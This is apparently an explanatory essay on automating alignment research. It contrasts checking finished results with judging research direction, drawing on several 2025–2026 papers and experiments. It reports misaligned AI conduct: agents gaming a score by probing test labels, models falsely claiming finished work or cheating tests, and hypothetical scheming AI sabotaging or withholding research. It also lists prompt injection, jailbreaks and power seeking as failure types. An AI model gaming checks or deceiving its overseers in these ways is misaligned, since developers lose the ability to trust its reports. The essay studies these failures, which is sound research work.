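# Judging an Automated Researcher's Choice of Direction and Checking Its Finished Results

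## Checking a result and judging a choice of direction

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks, from proposing ideas to running experiments and writing them up. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists seven such systems, most built for computer science. By then, papers from some of them had passed peer review at workshops of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, though the amount of human help varied considerably between papers.

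Many people who work on AI safety want advanced AI systems to do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this a leading proposal for aligning an AI far more capable than humans, but argue that it could go badly wrong.

The plan only works if people can tell good research from bad when a machine has done it. They have to check each finished result, meaning a completed experiment, proof or analysis and the claim its author draws from it. They also have to judge the research direction, which is the choice of problem, agenda, method and measure of success that determines which results get produced. Researchers disagree about how much trouble judging direction will cause. Some think work with checkable results is a sound place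 to start, while others expect that starting there would leave the choice of direction unexamined. A few groups have begun trying to measure AI systems' judgement of direction and to train it.

### What a check involves

The easiest check is to rerun the code. If the same code on the same data gives a different number, something is wrong and the checker can stop there. A match proves little, because a bug can produce the same wrong number twice. Replication is a stronger check, in which another person or system rebuilds the experiment from its description, with fresh data or new random seeds, and sees whether the effect reappears.

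Held-out tests guard against a machine learning failure in which a system does well only on examples it has in effect already seen. The researcher sets some data aside, uses none of it for training or tuning, and scores the system on it at the end. In mathematics, the equivalent safeguard is proof checking by a human referee or a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

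Someone then has to read the paper and check whether its claim follows from the data. A paper that measures accuracy on one family of puzzles but claims an improvement in general reasoning fails this check, even if all its numbers are right.

How well this works depends heavily on what the checker can see. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source automated researchers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a puzzle task invented so that neither system could have seen it in training. A hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, and the system has to find a method that predicts the verdicts. Neither system trained on the test data, and there was no sign that either picked the metric that made its results look best. But both sometimes substituted data they had made themselves, or used only part of the data they had, without saying so in the paper. Both also chose which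 experiments to report using an internal score that had access to test results, so they favoured runs with good test numbers even when the training or validation numbers were weak.

The same team then had a language model audit the output for faults of this kind. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when given the logs and code. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes verification that focuses on an output from verification that focuses on the process behind it. Logs let a checker do some of the second kind. But even a flawless audit of the logs would only establish that the system had answered its question properly.

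### The choices that come before a result

Suppose an AI company tells an automated researcher to make one of its models less deceptive. The project and its numbers are invented, but the choices in it are ordinary.

A model can be deceptive in several ways, so the automated researcher first has to choose which one to work on. The model might claim to have finished work that it hasn't, tell users comforting things that it has reason to think are false, or behave well only when it seems to be under test. The automated researcher chooses false claims of finished work. This is a real problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-5.5 lied about completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. False claims of finished work are also the easiest of the three behaviors to count.

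The next choice is the agenda, the broader line of work the project belongs to. The options include training the bad behaviour away, building a monitor that catches lies as they happen, and looking inside the network for signs of lying. The system chooses training, and its method is to train the model further on 5,000 examples in which an assistant admits that it failed. It could instead have tried to address the cause. For instance, the model may have learned to bluff because earlier training rewarded it for appearing to pass tests.

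The system measures success by the rate of false completion claims on 1,000 held-out coding tasks, as judged by a second model. This rate is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about but cannot measure directly. After the third training run, the rate has fallen from 30% to 6%, and the system stops and writes up its results. It could have gone on to ask what the remaining 6% have in common, or whether the trained model has started to mislead people about something else.

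Now the company checks the result. Rerunning the code gives 6% again, and a second team with new tasks gets 7%. No training example overlaps with a test task. A strict reviewer makes the system change its title from "less deceptive" to "fewer false claims of completion on coding tasks". The corrected claim is true, and the company can rely on it. But nobody can tell from the file whether the same weeks of computing would have been better spent finding out if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

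| Choice | What the system picked | What a check of the final result reveals | When people find out if the choice was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | False claims of finished work | Whether these became rarer; nothing about other deception | Perhaps only after deployment, if another kind does more harm |
| Agenda | Training the behaviour away | Nothing about monitors or work on the model's internals | After years, once rival agendas have results to compare |
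| Method | 5,000 examples of admitted failure | Whether it beat the alternatives that the system ran | Within weeks, if someone tries a rival method on the same tasks |
| Measure of success | Rate of false claims, scored by a second model | Whether the score is correct and, with logs, whether the system changed measures midway | When the score can be compared with honesty in real use, which may be never |
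| When to stop | After the third run | With logs, how many runs there were and which went unreported | When someone carries the work further |

The choices in these rows differ a lot in how well anyone can test them. A doubtful method is easy to test against a rival, so judging that choice is much like checking a result. Choices of problem and agenda are the hardest to test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, for example, Neel Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind, which studies the internals of neural networks, moved away from its ambition to reverse-engineer them and towards work that it can test on proxy tasks. That change could be sensible even if every earlier finding was true.

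### Why one cannot stand in for the other

To check a result, a reviewer takes the question as given and establishes whether the answer is true. Judging a direction means assessing, before the results are in, whether it is worth pursuing over its alternatives, most of which will never have results to compare.

A researcher can get a true result from a poor direction or a failed experiment from a good one. But if a line of work keeps producing results that nobody can replicate, that is decent evidence against it. A result that holds up is much weaker evidence that the direction was the right one to choose, because a neglected alternative might have held up just as well and mattered more.

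Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, give an example of the gap between checking a result and judging a direction. A project trained AI agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers, and tested four hypotheses. Training beat a simpler retrieval method on the project's own questions by 9.6 points for the smaller of two model sizes and by 14.5 points for the larger. The project could next give the agents tools that working scientists use, such as following citations and rating the reliability of sources, or it could let human experts approve, revise or redirect what the agents decide. The project's authors recommended the tools. A reader could verify every number in the summary and still not know whether that was the right choice. Trehan and Chopra write that somebody has to choose the direction before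 a verifiable objective is available, and that at present humans still choose the problems.

Waiting to see how the field responds is of limited help in judging a choice of direction. Citations take years to accumulate and, according to earlier work cited by Trehan and Chopra, track the visibility of authors and the prestige of venues more than the quality of the research. What other researchers go on to do is also an imperfect guide. *IdeaTaste* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores AI systems on how well they anticipate the later choices of human researchers. Its developers caution against reading too much into a low score, because a field takes up only a small part of the plausible problems in front of it, and a proposal that nobody pursued may still have been valuable.

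The mathematician Richard Hamming had the same difficulty judging his own career. After a 1986 talk, printed as Hamming (2008), *You and Your Research*, an audience member suggested that he had played down the luck that took him to Los Alamos and Bell Labs. Hamming agreed that there was some luck, but said "I don't know the alternate branches", and that he couldn't say how much luck had mattered until someone could show that those branches would have gone no better.

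### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Researchers in this area call tasks "crisp" or "fuzzy" depending on how easy they are to grade. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree about it. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, give the examples of proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about whether it was done well.

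A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, so asking more people, or asking them more carefully, doesn't remove the error. Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether as a historical example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through this medium, and physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905.

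The checks on the deception project are crisp, except for deciding whether the claim follows from the data. The choice of problem and agenda is clearly fuzzy. Showing that it is also hard to supervise requires evidence of systematic error as well as disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues do classify steering a body of research as hard to supervise.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* ranks work by how easy it is to evaluate, a scale that cuts across this one. "Number-go-up" tasks, where progress means a higher score, are the easiest. Normal empirical science is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating it, and he thinks a lot of alignment research belongs there. Conceptual work is the hardest. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, where the record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker, and he thinks some alignment research is like this.

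Safety research has fewer direct measures of success than research on capabilities (what AI systems can do). Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that an idea for improving capabilities eventually shows up in benchmark scores. The direct test of a safety idea, however, would be to deploy a powerful and possibly misaligned system and see what it does, which nobody can do safely.

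Alignment research does have some measures, and Leike lists several in *Alignment is not solved*. In automated auditing, one AI agent tries to get the model under study to behave badly, and another model grades what happens. He calls this very imperfect but still the best alignment metric available. He also grants that nobody may know how to reliably evaluate the use of research taste, but adds that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. That may well be true, but the time these decisions take is a poor guide to their importance, since a team can choose a problem in an afternoon and then spend months on it.

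### Research taste

Researchers commonly use "research taste" to mean skill at direction judgement and at the smaller choices within a project. Much of Hamming's talk is about this skill, though he doesn't use the phrase. He used to ask the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems of their field were, and a week or so later which important problems they were working on. To him, an important problem was one with a "reasonable attack". Time travel and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody knew how to begin.

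By that test alone, the deception project looks excellent, because it had an attack from the first day. But Hamming also complained that the average scientist spends nearly all his time on problems he himself believes will not be important. He also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed often worked harder than the rest but ended up on "slightly the wrong thing", though he admitted he couldn't prove which caused which.

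Chris Olah, known for his work on the internals of neural networks, defines taste more narrowly. In *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021), which he labels a rough note, taste is roughly the ability to choose good problems. It is hard to develop because a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. His exercises give more feedback, but of lower quality. One is to have a respected mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. Another is to watch what happens when other people try an idea you once had, which is about as close as anyone gets to seeing one of Hamming's alternate branches. It is debatable whether a mentor's rating is a good proxy for a real test. Christian Szegedy, whose reply Olah reprints, said that most of his errors in research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this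 but warned of survivorship bias, since the people who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to give advice.

Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, treats truth-seeking and prioritisation as separate mindsets, a split close to the one between checking a result and choosing a direction. He defines taste more broadly than Olah does, including every open-ended decision in research, such as which anomaly to chase, which experiment would separate two hypotheses, and what the main point of a messy set of findings is. He thinks people learn taste rather than being born with it, much as a neural network learns from examples, but the examples arrive slowly. Feedback on the design of an experiment can come within hours or days, but feedback on the choice of a problem may take months or years, so a researcher's judgement about experiments usually matures well before their judgement about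 what to work on.

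## The case for starting with research whose results can be checked

The idea of handing alignment research over to machines goes back to a proposal Jan Leike made in 2022, when he worked at OpenAI. He argued that people could build an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to work out how to align its more capable successors, instead of solving the whole alignment problem themselves. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the start-up practice of releasing the simplest version of a product that works. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because a machine that matched them could work faster and try many more things at once.

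The proposal depends on the claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it. OpenAI took the same view that year, calling evaluation "substantially easier" than production, especially with AI assistance, and expected its human researchers to spend more and more of their effort on review. Leike applied the claim to ideas as well as finished results. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and wondered what the best of a million machine-written ideas would look like. His claim about judging research directions needs separate evidence.

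In 2023 OpenAI formed a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to carry out the plan. According to the introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to align superintelligent AI by first building a trustworthy human-level automated researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

Leike now works at Anthropic, and the version of the plan he gives in *Alignment is not solved* relies more on measurement. He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which took up a good part of its 2025 oversight research. But besides automated auditing, he points to control, where automated attacks can test whether the safeguards around a model hold. In other areas, he suggests that people could write a scoring rubric, let automated researchers optimise against it, and keep fixing it until it is hard to game.

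### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" to mean AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He considers this an easier target than an aligned superintelligence, since anyone able to build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. He also points out that in capabilities research, people take it for granted that AIs will help build superintelligence.

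He first explains why evaluation matters. If developers can tell good research from bad, they can use those judgments to train a system, or at least keep adjusting it until its work improves. If they can't, the system may learn to write what its reviewers like to hear, or to cheat the test. The reviewers may also not know how to judge its work.

Carlsmith thinks most real evaluation looks at both the output and the process behind it. He gives the example of a detective judging Bob's alibi. The alibi's detail and consistency count in Bob's favour only because the detective doubts Bob could invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence.

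People can use other AI systems to check outputs better, an approach known as scalable oversight. They might split a hard evaluation into smaller ones, or have two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith isn't sure how much this can help. He doubts that a giant team of average online gig workers could judge new work in string theory well, even if they could split the task into pieces and listen to AIs debate it.

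Checks on process would have to cover some of the research whose results can't be checked. Researchers can study how an AI's behaviour carries over from work they can grade to work they can't. For instance, they could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still grade, and use the results as evidence of how it would do on problems beyond their own ability. Tools for looking inside the model could add evidence about whether it is trying to do good work.

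Carlsmith classes empirical alignment research with normal science. He credits science's good record to experiments, which constrain people's ideas, and to the formal methods of mathematics. Empirical alignment research also has experiments, and in some respects it is better placed than biology, because researchers have unusually good access to a model's behaviour and internals and can run tests at computer speed. One of his examples is the finding that training a language model on insecure code makes it notably misaligned. People can argue about why this happens, but the competing explanations often make predictions that researchers can test.

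His last step is to use automated empirical research to make conceptual research safer to automate. For example, physicists from other fields could use an AI to try to reproduce recent string theory results it has never seen. This would show whether a given oversight method lets people get good work out of a system whose work they can't judge directly. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI debate helps readers find them, or ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Automated researchers could help people run huge numbers of these tests and invent new ones.

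This is a good answer to the objection that automating conceptual research is circular because people would need trustworthy conceptual research first. It works less well for choices of direction, because most of these tests need an answer that somebody already knows. For a choice between research agendas, somebody would have to know which agenda was best, and people rarely get to see how the alternatives would have turned out, as Hamming found with his own career.

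Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. He includes research agendas, threat models, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and high-level strategy, so long as nobody can yet test them. Choosing a problem and agenda is therefore mostly conceptual work, the kind where he trusts human evaluation least. He nonetheless assumes that the path to safe superintelligence will require a lot of it. He is cautiously optimistic that the MVP won't depend on major conceptual advances, but says that conceptual work could still help people build it, for example by clarifying how to prioritise between empirical projects.

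He also notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose judgement should define the level of a top human expert. Mistakes in alignment research can also do more harm than mistakes elsewhere. If an AI cheats in capabilities research and a training run fails, the developers can try again. If a safety case is flawed and the catastrophe it was supposed to rule out happens, they may not get another chance.

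For most of the argument, Carlsmith assumes that the AI isn't scheming, that is, secretly working against its overseers to gain power. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back good ideas. Holding back ideas is especially hard to catch by checking results, because the results the AI does hand over could all be correct.

### Nine agents and one score

Researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme have since tested automated researchers on alignment problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for a future AI smarter than them.

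The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Here the student is the strong model after training with the weak teacher, and the ceiling is how well the same model does when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

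The main task was to predict which reply in a chat people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and got a PGR of 0.23. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. That took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. They also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. Some worked out the correct labels for test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a post about the same experiment, reports that the team caught and disqualified the cheating entries.

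Performance on new kinds of data is better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second method the team tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a good enough signal out of the model, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were found on.

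In this experiment, the agents did better when people told them roughly where to look. Each of the nine started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine without suggestions quickly converged on a few ideas and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic says it still scored almost triple the human baseline. More detailed guidance hurt performance in development runs, where the agents did worse when required to follow a fixed workflow and much worse when required to work from a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance.

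### Ten alignment failures

The strongest demonstration so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that fix ten common kinds of misbehaviour in small open models.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, pick a method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code, mainly to make sure the method didn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

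On each benchmark, a method was scored by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean penalises uneven results, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were excluded, whatever their safety score.

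| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
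| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a gratuitous advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
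| Sycophancy | Gives in to what the user believes | 26% |

These gains carried over to settings the agents hadn't optimised for. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which also improved.

They also ran a behavioural audit with a tool called Petri, in which one AI invents scenarios to draw out the bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst thing the model does from 1 to 10. Nobody had used Petri scores to pick the methods. The trained models came out safer on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. The score for prompt injection fell sharply, from 8.7 to 2.1, but the improvement on deception was modest. The winning method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but its audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from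 the middle of the leaderboard did about as well.

The check for lost capabilities was not very sensitive. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues explain that their samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, so the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

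In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, which is impressive for so little data. The released model closed 72%. But this time the agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

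### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to write down a training method, which the team then implemented.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. No human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero on three of the seven. But the humans never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix them. The agents could learn from each attempt, and their result is the best of roughly 150 tries. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. It mainly shows that many attempts with fast feedback beat a single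 guess by an expert.

The team also used the human ideas to compare human and agent choices of direction more directly. It started 30 new runs from one human idea each, telling the agents to implement the idea faithfully and then build on it, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents picked their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, the team also gave five agents five different human ideas. This made the search more varied at first, but the advantage was gone within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

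Chen and colleagues conclude that current automated researchers may not need guidance from experienced humans. That conclusion is too broad if "guidance" includes choosing the problem, because each human idea was a training method for a failure that people had already picked, along with the benchmarks. The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which starting suggestions clearly helped. Perhaps the shared literature survey already gave every run enough ideas, or perhaps a vague hint is more useful to an agent than a detailed plan.

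The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues reran the prompt-injection search with one benchmark instead of the full set, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on one of them the model got worse. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark, and the average change on unseen tests was close to zero for all three. A reviewer who reran the prompt-injection code on the chosen benchmark would have confirmed the 70.9% without learning that the gain didn't carry over to the other two. The agents did well in the main study partly because people had chosen a good set of benchmarks for them.

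### What people decided and what the agents decided

The two experiments divide the decisions between people and agents in much the same way.

| Decision | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People: weak-to-strong supervision | People: ten failures, usually one per run |
| Measure of success | People: PGR on held-out test data | People: benchmark scores, with a capability check |
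| Models and test data | People: one pair of models and three datasets | People: small open models, and benchmarks they had inspected by hand |
| Budget | People: nine agents with unlimited scoring; the run took five days | People: half an hour of training per method, up to 48 hours per run |
| Starting point | People: a vague suggestion for each agent | Agents, except in the runs that began from a human idea |
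| Training method | Agents | Agents, within rules against copying stronger models or using test data |
| What to try next and what to drop | Agents | Agents |

People made all the choices that determine what the research is about. This is an obvious objection to the approach, but its supporters say it is the plan. Wen and colleagues write that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. In their view, clearly defined problems use up time that researchers could give to "vaguer, riskier bets", where human judgement matters most, so handing over those problems should leave people more time to choose directions. Chen and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

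Anthropic also acknowledges that it picked a problem that is unusually easy to automate, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Carlsmith's MVP also allows for human oversight. He imagines that people might let automated research run while they evaluate it, and intervene when they see something wrong.

This is a reasonable defence of the two experiments, since neither is presented as evidence that AI can set an agenda. It holds for the wider plan only if people can keep setting direction once the agents produce far more work than anyone can read.

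Some of the same researchers also suspect that research taste matters less than people think. Anthropic suggests that agents that can run many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise require very good taste. Wen and colleagues say their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. If taste proves hard to automate, Leike would similarly let models try lots of things, including many that someone with better taste would skip, then filter the findings and have the models replicate the interesting ones. He also thinks developers could probably train models on examples of good taste.

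This is plausible for choosing a method when a test takes half an hour on one GPU, but much less plausible for choosing a problem. Agents can try 150 ways of reducing sycophancy and keep the best one, but they have no score for whether sycophancy was the right failure to work on. Filtering the findings afterwards still requires someone to decide which ones are interesting.

Chen and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring, so agents have nothing to optimise. Others may only appear when a model works on its own for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. They propose training one model to predict which failures the next generation of AI will have, using earlier generations as examples, and another to predict whether a fix will work before anyone tests it.

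Anthropic's more ambitious hope is that agents will find weak-to-strong methods that work across many domains. People could then use those methods to train AI systems on tasks that are hard to grade, such as scoping research projects, which is Anthropic's own example. That would put Carlsmith's last step into practice, but the methods would have to transfer much more reliably than the ones the agents have found so far.

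## The case that the choice of direction goes unexamined

In the experiments so far, people chose the problems and benchmarks, and agents looked for methods. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a larger programme in which agents gradually take over alignment research and each generation of agents helps to establish whether the next one is safe. They argue that the staff of such a programme could come to believe that a dangerous system was safe, even if none of the agents was trying to deceive anyone. Most of their argument is about errors in research and in how people combine it. They say very little about the choice of direction, which is central to other critics' arguments.

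### From many results to one estimate

Suppose a developer has a system called Agent N and wants to build its successor, Agent N+1. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align the successor. At the end, somebody has to estimate how likely it is that they succeeded:

$$P(\text{Agent N+1 is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence})$$

Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report, or one person's judgement after reading the evidence. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

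The assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated. If a developer estimated a 1% chance of scheming for each of a hundred systems, about one should turn out to be a schemer. When the new agent will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer will have a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0, the first in the chain, could be scheming and sabotage the work. Or agents and people together could fail to find a way to align the next system, but then the developer would at least know that it has no solution.

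Producing an assessment involves at least two tasks that they consider hard to supervise. One is measurement, because researchers can only study proxies, such as honesty tests or small models they have deliberately made misaligned, and then have to judge how much they can infer about the real system. Another is combining the evidence, which is difficult even when every piece of it is correct.

### Errors that get past reviewers

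If human judgement on a task is systematically flawed, an agent trained on that judgement will learn the flaws. Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI-written research to be harder to find, mainly because training on human approval selects for work that looks right to reviewers, which tends to leave the errors they don't notice.

Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer is looking for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that. Other errors may be in arguments that people can't follow, and agents will produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

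There is some evidence that models behave worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. But that cheating was caught, and they concede that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. The prediction that errors will become harder to catch seems reasonable, but this finding doesn't test it.

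### Ten correct papers

Bowkis and colleagues then imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each sound on its own and each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the ten are independent, the risk looks low. But perhaps all ten depend on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, and nobody has noticed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming at 20%. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the ten results shift the odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance of scheming falls to roughly 1 in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten tests would look just as reassuring for a schemer. The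 chance of scheming then falls only to about 1 in 41.

Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure, however carefully anyone checked them, but one good test of the theory could change it a great deal. So the problem is partly one of direction. The developer has too many papers based on the theory and lacks a good test of it, which reviewing the existing papers won't provide.

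Shared theories are only one source of correlation, since the agents also share weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases. Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model, but others are not. To simplify things, a developer could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's judgement of what is important.

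Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this either, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Experts may also disagree about the smaller questions in an assessment, such as how relevant an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model is to Agent N+1. Splitting the assessment into such questions still helps if each is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how far that holds for alignment research. The answers must then be recombined, which is simple in debate because the parts form a deductive argument. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities with complicated dependencies, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods can't recombine those satisfactorily.

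### The footnote on steering

"Steering a body of research" appears in the paper only in a footnote, as another important task that is fuzzy and hard to supervise. People doing this task have to divide resources efficiently between research directions, which requires assessing whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

The paper doesn't develop the point. It mentions that whole fields have put huge effort into unproductive hypotheses, which is some evidence that human judgement of direction is unreliable. But it gives no worked example of a bad choice of direction and no estimate of the harm such choices do.

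The paper may have a good reason to leave the choice of direction unexamined. If agents spend years on the wrong problems and find no way to align the next system, the developer knows it has no solution. The paper sets aside this kind of failure, which wastes years of work but doesn't mislead anyone. The ten papers are different because a narrow body of research can make the developer falsely confident, so the footnote's question about breadth arguably belongs in the main argument.

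### Who chooses, early and late

Bowkis and colleagues sketch two stages of automation. In the early stage, agents optimise metrics, build test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour. People set the targets and broad research directions and put together the safety assessment, perhaps by something as informal as a survey of research staff. The experiments by Wen, Chen and their colleagues fit this early stage.

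Even at this stage, agents make many small choices. When an agent tests a model by trying to provoke bad behaviour, it decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Together, these choices affect whether the experiment is valid and how much it depends on other experiments.

In the later stage, agents come up with new research paradigms and metrics and propose directions within them. They also increasingly write the safety assessments, which may gradually come to use concepts people don't know. People evaluate the results, allocate resources and provide "high-level steering". Bowkis and colleagues compare these people to a funding body that evaluates the research it has paid for.

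People choose the direction in both stages, at least formally, but a funding body mostly chooses among the proposals it receives. If all of those come from copies of one model, the funding body may never see a direction that the model tends to overlook.

A bad choice of metric can spread further than any other bad decision, because any flaw in the metric carries over into all the research that optimises it. At present, people invent the metrics. The score in the weak-to-strong experiment, for instance, came from earlier human research. Later, agents will invent their own, and Bowkis and colleagues expect these to contain more flaws that are hard to spot.

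Suppose an agent proposes to measure a model's honesty by how well its answers match its written reasoning. People approve the metric because it sounds sensible. A model can score well by being honest, but also by writing reasoning that supports its lies. A hundred agents then spend a month raising the score. They report their improvements accurately, and every replication succeeds because it uses the same metric.

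Chen and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when their prompt-injection method did well on the chosen benchmark but failed on two others. They noticed because they had the other two benchmarks for comparison, which a field that has settled on one metric may lack. A misaligned system could also deliberately steer research away from whatever might expose it, but all of these problems can occur without deliberate steering.

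### Strategic judgement as the bottleneck

David Africa gives direction a much larger role than Bowkis and colleagues do. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), he argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, rather than technical execution.

He expects AI to automate a task quickly if people can check the output easily, specify the task well and get fast feedback. It also helps if training data is plentiful and the task doesn't draw on many fields. These properties tend to occur together, so he sorts research into four kinds of work.

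| Kind of work | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation of most alignment-relevant tasks within 6 to 12 months |
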